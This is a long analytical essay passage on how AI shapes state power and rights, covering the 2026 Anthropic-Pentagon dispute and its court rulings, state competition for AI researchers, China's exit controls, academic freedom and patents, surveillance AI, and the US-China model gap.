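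In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude's terms of use forbade, among other things, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

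Anthropic refused, and its chief executive gave a different reason for each of the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

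According to DW, the department's spokesman said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have restricted it little in practice. The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the administration. A company may criticise the government or decline its business, Thayer argues, but a supplier that reserves control over military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

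This is a serious argument, since Americans can vote out a president but not the head of Anthropic. But "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and Amodei complained that the law permits too much. A contract could set stricter limits sooner than Congress could. Both sides also agreed that the department could buy its AI from someone else.

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his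 staff.

### Why one supplier had so little leverage

The game of exit and voice helps to explain why Anthropic's refusal did not work. Anthropic could leave because it had many other customers. But for the refusal to work, the department also had to value Anthropic's cooperation more than unrestricted use, and that depended on how much better Claude was than the next-best model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestricted use is worth 1 to the department, Claude is worth 10 and a competitor's model is worth 9.5. If the department refuses Anthropic's terms and switches to the competitor, it gains 1 and loses only 0.5, so it does better to refuse even though Claude is useful. If every leading company had insisted on the same limits, the department would have lost 10 by refusing. Hegseth seems to have reasoned similarly. At the February meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities"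 and added that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

The government also tried to make leaving harder. The order to contractors threatened Anthropic's business with private companies, and the government could have used the Defense Production Act to prevent it from leaving at all. A government that badly needs a company may prefer force to concessions, as East Germany did with its workers.

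Fortunato (2026), in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, describes a "mutual capture" between Washington and the AI firms, in which the state needs the firms to keep its technological lead and the firms need its subsidies and protection. The dispute suggests that the state depends on the firms as a group much more than on any one of them. Competition between suppliers weakens a supplier that wants to limit what the government does. Fortunato argues that in China there is no meaningful separation between state objectives and corporate behaviour in strategic technology. A Chinese supplier would have even less room to refuse government demands.

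Anthropic's surveillance clause also protected only Americans, and only for as long as the company wanted to offer that protection. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence work, and he wrote that democracies must use AI to defeat autocratic adversaries.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts and has had different results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it due process. She found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. She also noted that a senior official had written "I think we are very close here" about a new contract the day after Hegseth signed the designation, which suggests that the official did not fear sabotage. Lin left the department free to choose its suppliers but set aside the broader penalties.

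On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion of Anthropic, under a different law, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a full account of the opinion. The law that Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but this one covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it depends on the company's conduct and does not require bad motives. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

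The department can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. Other agencies may use it, and several have worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

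When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI during an active war. The foreign conflict thus made it harder for a courted firm to use the law against its own government, which is nearly the opposite of what the older argument implies.

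Anthropic's lawsuit may still do more for citizens than its bargaining did. Lin's ruling relied on the constitutional protection of free speech, which covers newspapers, trade unions and private people as much as a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Other courts need not follow the ruling, and a higher court may overturn it. But a commercial court in Dubai could not have made such a ruling. It might have awarded Anthropic damages for breach of contract, but that would not have protected anyone else.

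### Whether investors need everyone to have rights

Companies have a selfish reason to want limits on rulers, since a government that punishes one firm can punish the next. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic makes a similar point about American companies in general in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Business groups and civil-liberties campaigners both supported Anthropic in court. The Clearinghouse's list of supporters includes four technology trade associations, the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

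Investors have more to fear from autocrats. In 2017 the Saudi government detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in a luxury hotel in Riyadh, and released most of them after they agreed to hand over assets. In 2021 the ruler of Dubai abolished by decree an arbitration centre that many foreign companies had named in their contracts. Pending cases eventually continued elsewhere, but companies learned that rulers can abolish the special legal institutions they create.

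Even mild concern among investors about whether a government can be trusted could make rights for everyone a better choice than a special court. In the earlier illustration, with a labour share of 0.1, rights for everyone would need to attract slightly over 6% more capital to beat a court that attracted 5% more.

Such a premium is hard to find in the decisions of 2026. Investors put about $81 billion into Anthropic's shares in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever, while the company was still fighting the US government. They may have trusted American courts, or only expected very large profits. Some investors may even find an autocracy more predictable. Essaid (2026) argues in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

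Investors in data centres should be more careful than Montesquieu's merchants, who could move their wealth abroad when a ruler turned on them. A company can't move a half-built data centre, so it needs protection before it starts building. But American companies in the Gulf have protection that doesn't depend on the local courts. If Abu Dhabi seized their data centres, Washington could stop the supply of new chips, and the ones inside would be out of date within a few years. Investors with that kind of backing have little need to care whether the host country's citizens have rights.

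## Whether competition for talent still protects people

States compete for the people who design AI models as well as for chips. These people can leave a country and take most of what they know with them. Experts who refuse to live under a repressive government therefore give it a reason to treat people better, though perhaps only the experts themselves.

### What a scarce expert can ask for

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher values a position abroad at $500,000 a year, counting pay, freedom, access to chips and anything else she cares about. Visa trouble, distance from her parents and working in a second language would together be as bad for her as losing $100,000 a year. She stays if she values her position at home at $400,000 or more. To attract her, a foreign state has to offer a position worth over $100,000 a year more to her than the one she has, so the difficulty of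 moving favours the country she already lives in.

Her government can respond to the foreign offer in three ways:

- It can improve rights for everyone, which makes her own position better too.
- It can give privileges to her and a few people like her, such as high pay or a laboratory that the censors leave alone.
- It can make leaving harder. If exit permits raise the cost of moving to $300,000, a position worth $200,000 is enough to keep her.

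Whether a country offers experts rights or privileges depends largely on how many of them it needs to keep. Suppose the freedom to speak and publish is worth $50,000 a year to each expert. A country with 5,000 experts could deny them that freedom and compensate them with $250 million a year in extra pay. If it had to keep five million doctors, engineers and other mobile professionals, the same compensation would cost $250 billion a year. A ruler who thinks a free press might bring him down will readily accept the $250 million expense, especially if private companies pay it.

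### Where AI researchers train and work

The United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025, more than four times as many as India (50,460) or Germany (48,520), according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per 100,000 people, about 110, compared with 65 in the United States. The data don't include China.

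America's lead built up over decades, but far fewer people now add to it. Its net gain (arrivals minus departures) fell from a peak twelve-month average of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If these averages count people per month, as seems likely, the yearly gain fell from about 3,900 to about 310.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a summary of the same findings, says the number of researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. But the accompanying chart shows net flows, meaning arrivals minus departures. If arrivals held steady at 1,000 a month while departures rose from 870 to 974, the net gain would fall by 80%. So the United States gains far fewer of these people from migration than it did, but the number arriving may not have fallen.

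Most of the Chinese researchers who were already in America have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers with undergraduate degrees from China who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. But China gained more than this count suggests, because one of the ten was Yang Zhilin. He founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, and has raised more than a billion dollars for it.

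The next generation seems less drawn to America. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of leading researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. More of those who had studied in China were staying there. Yet Chinese graduates also grew from 27% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2019 to 38% in 2022 (the 2022 figure is from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*). Both changes could happen at once because China was producing so many more researchers.

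More recent data from the consulting firm BCG cover all fields, not only AI. Its *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) reports that international moves by people with doctorates fell by 19% in a year, and that English-speaking countries lost ground to continental Europe. Moves may have fallen because researchers are happier where they are. If they fell because visas and borders have become harder to get past, researchers everywhere have lost some leverage.

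### Freedom, pay, visas and chips

Many researchers say that freedom matters to them. *China in Transition*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI, reports that in a March 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States were considering leaving because the research environment had worsened under the Trump administration. But considering a move doesn't commit anyone to it, and angry people are more likely to answer such a survey.

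Chinese researchers in America had more specific complaints, about security of person and privacy. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas, customs officers who searched phones and laptops, and prosecutions that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. These problems drove few of the 100 researchers in the sample to leave, perhaps because the alternative was worse or the work was better in America.

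Employers evidently believe that pay helps attract talent. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered a 24-year-old AI researcher about $250 million over four years, after he had turned down half as much. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that summer that recruits also wanted as many chips as possible and as few people as possible to manage.

Career prospects help to explain why China keeps more of its graduates. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, Chinese researchers had few chances to work at the forefront of AI in China, but now they can do so in their own language. China improved its position in the competition for talent without expanding people's rights. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also each had a small net gain of AI authors and inventors in 2025, about three a month if the Stanford figures are monthly.

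None of this evidence properly separates researchers' motives for moving, because a researcher who moves from Boston to Abu Dhabi gets a different salary, different chips and different laws at once. Still, political voice seems unlikely to matter much, since immigrants usually can't vote for years, if ever, and many researchers move anyway. They need a dependable visa and the freedom to work without officials treating them as spies, and a government could provide both without holding elections.

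### What states offer foreign researchers

Europe has come closest to using rights to compete for talent. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched a €500 million programme called Choose Europe and promised to write the freedom of scientific research into EU law. Such a law would also protect researchers already in the EU, such as a historian in Budapest with no plans to move. A French university, Aix-Marseille, had already offered American scientists a "safe place for science", and almost 300 people applied for about 20 places. Many of them feared for their funding as well as their freedom. The offer was not aimed at AI researchers, who have far better-paid alternatives, and the contract Meta reportedly offered was worth about half of Choose Europe's entire budget.

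In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, if the worker was outside the country. The fee is 5% of a year's pay for a researcher earning $2 million at a company, but more than eighteen months' pay for a junior researcher earning $65,000 at a university. Foreign students already in the country could generally switch to the visa without the fee, and the government could waive it in the national interest. The policy therefore did little to keep out the few people rivals want most, but it made coming much harder for less sought-after workers.

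The fee's supporters argued that companies used the visa to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. Rivalry with China does not explain the fee very well, since a government concerned only with that rivalry would want as many good engineers as it could get.

China moved in the opposite direction on 1 October 2025, when it introduced the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. Many Chinese people objected online because their own graduates were struggling to find work. Although China made entry easier, it did not loosen its censorship to attract foreign talent.

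### China's limits on leaving

China also appears to be stopping some of its own experts from leaving, partly through official rules. A new exit and entry regulation signed by Premier Li Qiang, and announced in Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets ministries stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on technology exports, or similar rules, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for such a ban. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they may withhold this information if sharing it could affect national security. They could easily use that exception in a case about AI.

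Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the regulation fairly narrowly. They argue that the authorities cannot use this provision against someone merely because of their occupation or employer, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit permits. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian is less confident. He told the news agency AFP that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that outsiders would learn how officials used the power only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

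In April 2026, China's planning agency also publicly blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta had bought for $2 billion, and gave no reasons, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The *Financial Times*, cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), reported that two of the company's founders lived in Singapore but were summoned to a meeting in Beijing in March and told they could not leave China. If the report is correct, even experts who have moved abroad can lose their leverage when they return.

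Reports of wider controls on AI staff also rely on unnamed sources. In May, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes employers asking researchers to hand over their passports.

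In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) adds in *怕都跑去美國？*, a summary for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that this was not a complete travel ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered all the families. Many outlets repeated these stories, but they took them from Bloomberg, so their coverage is not independent confirmation.

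The new regulation does not confirm the reports either. It allows bans on people who have broken a rule, but the reported controls apply to people who have not been accused of anything. If the reports are accurate, China's most valuable engineers are less free to take a holiday in Thailand than an ordinary shopkeeper, and the state is denying them that right because it needs them.

Such controls make talent harder to keep in the long run. A student who expects to lose her passport once she becomes valuable has a reason to leave before then, and a researcher already in California has a reason not to return. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, the director of the research centre Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent. But a government in a hurry may accept the loss of some future researchers to keep the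 ones it needs now.

### Whether AI makes talent easy to buy

All of these policies assume that human experts will remain scarce. Drago and Laine expect AI to end that scarcity. They argue that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today because it is rare, people without talent in a field struggle to recognise it in others, and the best people often care about something besides money, such as a scientific question or an artistic vision. By contrast, anyone with enough chips could copy an AI that does research. It would cost less than a person and do whatever work its owner chose. A government could then get excellent research without making the country a place where excellent researchers wanted to live.

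AI can also make skilled people more productive without replacing them. Stanford HAI cites studies that found a 26% productivity gain in software development, and reports that gains are largest in structured work whose results are easy to measure.

While this lasts, the best researchers may become more valuable. Suppose AI raises everyone's output by half. A brilliant researcher's output might rise from 10 to 15 and an average one's from 2 to 3, so the gap between them would grow from 8 to 12. A government would then gain more than before by attracting the brilliant researcher.

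Drago and Laine expect AI to take longer to master work that requires planning far ahead. They also think developers will find it harder to train AI for work whose quality is hard to judge objectively. Inventing a new scientific method often involves both difficulties.

The difficulty of judging research also weakens their claim that AI will make talent easy to buy, because a buyer who cannot judge human talent may not be able to judge AI research either. If a government runs a thousand AI researchers and half of them produce something useful, it needs someone who can tell which half, and for a while that person could still bargain for a great deal.

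But that period may be short. Drago and Laine think human achievement in the hard sciences may end within a few years, because AI improves quickly where answers are easy to check. They cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found in early 2025 that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. At that pace, AI would go from completing an hour's work to completing a working month's in a little over four years. METR's tasks were mostly software tasks, though, and a research programme involves more than programming. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

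Younger and less experienced people may lose their leverage first. Stanford HAI reports that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. AI is probably not the only cause, since technology companies overhired during the pandemic and then cut back. But if AI takes over routine work before it can invent new methods or check results reliably, states will compete for fewer and fewer people, who may do extremely well until AI can replace them too.

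### How many people this protects

The 21 countries in the Stanford data together have about 523,000 AI authors and inventors. In the United States, they make up about one person in 1,500. The group that governments compete for is much smaller. Sheehan and Zhuang's original sample had 675 authors from 175 of the 1,428 papers at the 2019 conference, which implies about 5,500 authors in all, or somewhat fewer because some wrote several papers. The conference has since grown several times larger, but its authors are still very few compared with any large country's population, so a ruler can treat them well while treating everyone else badly.

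Schooling is the protection most likely to spread well beyond the experts, because no government knows which six-year-old will become a great AI researcher. To find one in 1,500, it has to teach all 1,500 mathematics. Sheehan and Zhuang recommend more investment in American high schools partly for this reason. China could not have produced nearly half of the researchers sampled at the 2022 conference without educating a very large number of children. This gives governments an incentive to provide schools, but not free speech or elections, and the incentive would fade if AI systems that do research became cheaper than human researchers.

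A law that protects a computer scientist's freedom of research is likely to protect her university colleagues in history and sociology too. But visas, salaries and laboratories benefit only the people who receive them and, to some extent, their families.

Restrictions can also spread to people no government is competing for. The Chinese regulation that allows exit bans over technology also allows them for citizens who have broken the law abroad in ways that endanger "national security and interests". Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) points out that embassies and provincial governments can make that judgment. A student who joined a protest in London might therefore come home for the summer and be barred from leaving for three years.

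## Whether free societies still innovate faster

A government can keep its experts by holding their passports, but their research may suffer if they are frightened. Defenders of free societies have long claimed that scientists make more discoveries when they can choose their own questions, publish what they find and criticise each other. They also claim that a government learns about its mistakes sooner when people can speak openly. If they are right, protecting civil liberties gives a state an advantage over its rivals even when it already has all the money and soldiers it needs.

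Soviet biology shows how badly a ruler can damage research. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and many Soviet geneticists lost their jobs or their lives. Soviet physicists fared much better. By most accounts, Stalin called off a similar campaign against modern physics in 1949 because he wanted a nuclear bomb. So a ruler may protect free inquiry only in the fields he needs.

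Suppressing information can do far greater harm. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials afraid of punishment reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The government took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

AI might replace some of what freedom now provides. It could do research, and it could search messages, payments and camera footage for what people would never tell an official. But someone still has to choose the questions and decide whether to believe an unwelcome answer. A ruler who punishes people for bad news may well have his engineers train AI systems not to report it.

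### Academic freedom and patents

*Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) compared patent records for 157 countries between 1900 and 2015 with an index of academic freedom. For the index, more than 2,000 experts rated, among other things, how freely scholars could choose their research and exchange findings, and whether universities ran their own affairs. When a country's score rose by one standard deviation, about a third of the index's range, it filed 41% more patent applications two years later. Citations of its patents, a rough measure of quality, were 29% higher after five years.

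Audretsch and colleagues explain this by a division of labour between universities and companies. Early research is so uncertain that it goes best when researchers choose what to try. Once a company knows roughly what it wants to build, direction from above works well. If so, a repressive state could be poor at basic science and still very good at engineering.

A typical country in the sample filed only about six patent applications a year, so a 41% rise often means going from six to eight or nine, although the effect largely held among countries with many patents too. Countries that become freer may also be changing in other ways. When the researchers accounted for income, population and migration, in a smaller sample, the effect on applications fell to about 32%.

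China is the obvious exception. Its freedom score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.12 between 2011 and 2021, to below 0.25. By the study's main estimate, a fall that large should leave a country with about 12% fewer patent applications than it would otherwise have had. Yet China's applications roughly tripled over the decade. Subsidies encouraged many weak applications, and a freer China might have invented even more, but other factors evidently outweighed the loss of freedom.

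America's score fell slightly further, by 0.15, though from a much higher level. According to the University of Luxembourg, the research team estimates that the decline in academic freedom over that decade will reduce leading scientific countries' innovative capability by 5% to 8%. Such a loss puts a state at a competitive disadvantage only if its rivals don't suffer it too. If the United States and China both become less free, both may discover less without either falling behind.

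### What fear does to data

The more a government represses people, the more they hide their opinions out of fear. This leaves less useful information in the data it would use to train AI, so the AI performs worse. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Yang tested the idea on ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. He scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect sensitive posts, and found that self-censorship could cripple AI trained to automate censorship.

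This is a serious problem for a censor who learns from public posts, but less so for a government that can also see where people go, what they buy and whom they call, because people find it harder to fake all of that than to avoid a forbidden word.

Rulers face a difficult choice even when their data is good. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system for predicting dissent needs a threshold above which it labels someone a risk. A low threshold flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents.

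Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government's surveillance system watches ten million people, of whom 1,000 are organising against the government. At a low threshold, the system flags 900 of the organisers but also 1% of everyone else, about 100,000 innocent people. At a higher threshold, it flags 10,000 innocent people but only 500 organisers. Some of the innocent people flagged will be engineers and scientists, who may lose their jobs or decide to leave.

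Better engineering could make this dilemma much milder, even if, as Anastasopoulos and Lian say, it cannot remove it. A better system might catch the same 900 organisers while flagging only 10,000 innocent people. More than nine in ten of those flagged would still be innocent, but a ruler might accept that.

Local officials also add errors. Beijing judges them on how stable their areas are, so they have reason to manipulate the figures. Since 2022, China's internet regulator has required major platforms to register details of their recommendation algorithms and to update those details when the systems change. Beijing can therefore inspect the settings, but it still depends on people who may suffer if they report a problem.

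Not knowing what citizens think may also hurt rulers less than it seems to. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that repression makes a dictator less secure by hiding discontent from him. But Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that under heavy repression the opposition can't tell how popular the ruler is either. People who would join a revolt if they knew how many others agreed with them may stay at home.

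All this concerns how well an autocrat can detect opposition. It does not show that fear slows research on chips or language models, and repression seems to have helped research in one branch of AI.

### Police contracts and Chinese software

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China. They combined records of 9,267 protests and other signs of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and the software registered by 7,837 facial-recognition firms. Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. The researchers then examined what happened to the firms that sold it.

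A police contract counted as politically motivated if the area had experienced more unrest than the median in the previous quarter. Two years after winning its first such contract, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Many were for commercial customers. A firm's chance of beginning to export tripled.

Booming cities might simply have more of both unrest and innovation, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest that local weather predicted, and got similar results. They also found that police contracts led to more new software than contracts from other public bodies in the same places.

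A likely reason is data. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. A firm that works on such a system may be able to use what it learns to build a better product for shops or banks. But facial recognition depends unusually heavily on data that a surveillance state collects anyway. Language models are trained largely on text and computer code, and the police have no special supply of either.

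The results also suggest that political repression was not essential. Police contracts from calmer areas increased commercial innovation too, perhaps by only slightly less. Much of the benefit may have come from having a large customer with good data. Democracies can also be large customers. The American military's research agency, for example, paid for early work on the internet.

The study measured new products and major upgrades, which Beraja and colleagues acknowledge were mostly small inventions. Its data also end before the current generation of language models. The study is strong evidence that an autocracy can buy steady improvements in a technology it wants, but much weaker evidence that it can make great discoveries.

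The researchers also suggest that an autocrat who keeps needing AI for political control may be better able to promise its inventors that he won't seize their firms. This would be a very pure form of selective protection, because inventors would get secure property in return for helping the police watch everyone else.

### China's tradition of state science

The idea that a country can import science without importing political freedom is much older than AI. In *Shooting the Suns* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), Nicholas Bequelin traces it in China to the reformer Kang Youwei, who watched foreign powers carve up the country in the late nineteenth century. Kang concluded that Europe's strength had "nothing to do with philosophy". He wanted the state to send students abroad to study industry, machinery and warships, and apply what they learned when they returned.

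Deng Xiaoping's programme after 1978 was much the same. Under Mao, the government had persecuted scientists and closed schools and universities. Deng made science the centre of his plans for development, and later let private business grow. In 1984 an engineer named Wan Runnan helped to found China's first private computer company, which soon did better than the state's own efforts at software for typing Chinese characters. (Wan fled the country after supporting the protests of 1989.)

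Rivalry did give people in China more freedom, though only of some kinds. Scientists could do their work again, and ordinary people gained a good deal of personal freedom as the private economy grew. The Party kept strict control over the press, universities and any attempt to organise. Bequelin says that its censorship has never aimed to be total, partly because China needed some openness to catch up with other countries. This is largely what supporters of the older argument would expect, except that the new freedoms stopped well short of free speech and never included elections.

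Foreign threats kept pressure on China to improve its technology. The American victory over Iraq in 1991 showed Chinese commanders that their forces were decades behind. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American spying gave Beijing another reason to want its own technology.

Bequelin also writes that fewer advanced chips, smaller capital markets, poorer consumers and difficulty attracting foreign talent still hold China back. Property is not very secure either. In 2020 the authorities stopped the share offering of Ant Group, the financial company linked to Alibaba, and its founder Jack Ma largely disappeared from public view for five years. This showed entrepreneurs that success would not protect them, but people still founded AI companies, perhaps because the possible rewards were so large.

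### How far behind Chinese models are

The leading Chinese models are mostly *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make them work and run the models on their own machines, while the leading American models are mostly closed. Evaluators measure the lag between the two by finding when the best closed model first reached an open model's current score.

In 2026, estimates of the lag behind the leading AI models ranged from four to eight months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives several figures for open models in general. NDTV reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute.

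| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months on average |
| UK institute, in NDTV, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

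The British institute had estimated a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its figures China was catching up. Epoch AI's overall estimate of the gap grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The estimates differ between tests by as much as they have changed over time.

A company's own tests can give a more flattering picture. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July, it published results showing K3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But a joint British and American assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found K3 significantly below the newest leading models in cyber capabilities.

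How much a six-month lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every six months, a country six months behind has models that can complete tasks half as long, or a quarter as long if it doubles every three months. These comparisons leave out any models that the companies have not released.

American companies have had more and better chips than Chinese ones, and the US government has restricted China's access to them since 2022, so the gap does not measure the value of freedom. With equal chips, China might be level or ahead. Still, these figures are enough to rule out the theory that repressive states cannot do advanced AI research at all.

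### How much of the progress is copying

Chinese companies may be close behind because they learn directly from American models. In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce such answers. Developers everywhere use distillation on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products.

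In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which show increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

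The documents are strong evidence that the practice is widespread, but they don't show how good the Chinese models would be without it. The size of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show this either. A developer that only copied would always be some months behind, because it would have to wait for a new model, gather its answers and train on them. The Decoder cites an Epoch AI analysis in which every top-ranked model since 2023 was American. Copying would produce that pattern, but a shortage of chips could too.

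Chinese developers have contributed ideas of their own, such as GRPO, a training method that DeepSeek published in 2024 and researchers in many countries adopted. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also built products on top of Chinese open models. Distillation therefore seems more likely to be one of several factors in China's catching up than the whole explanation, though it could still account for a large part of it.

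If American officials are right, free inquiry in the United States may still produce the discoveries, but the country's rivals get much of the benefit within a year. That would not be unusual, judging by Milner and Solstad's figures on how heavily most countries rely on foreign technology. If the officials are wrong, China can do more of the work itself under its present system. In either case, a Chinese leader has little reason to allow free speech for the sake of AI. Better protection against distillation would increase the reward for inventing things first, but it would give him a reason to expand freedom only if he thought more freedom would help China invent them.

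### Spreading a technology through the economy

The country that invents a technology may not gain the most from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that this is especially true of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which almost every industry can use. They make a whole economy more productive only after thousands of firms have spent a long time learning to use them. Firms learn faster in a country with many ordinary engineers, which requires suitable schools, universities and technical associations.

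Ding compares this theory with the more common view that a great power rises by dominating a few new industries. He finds that adoption better explains Britain's early lead in the Industrial Revolution, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and the outcome of Japan's challenge to America in the late twentieth century. In a 2023 article he adds the early post-war Soviet Union as a warning that counting only inventions can make a state look stronger than it is. He also found China "far from being" a science and technology superpower, because it was weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it.

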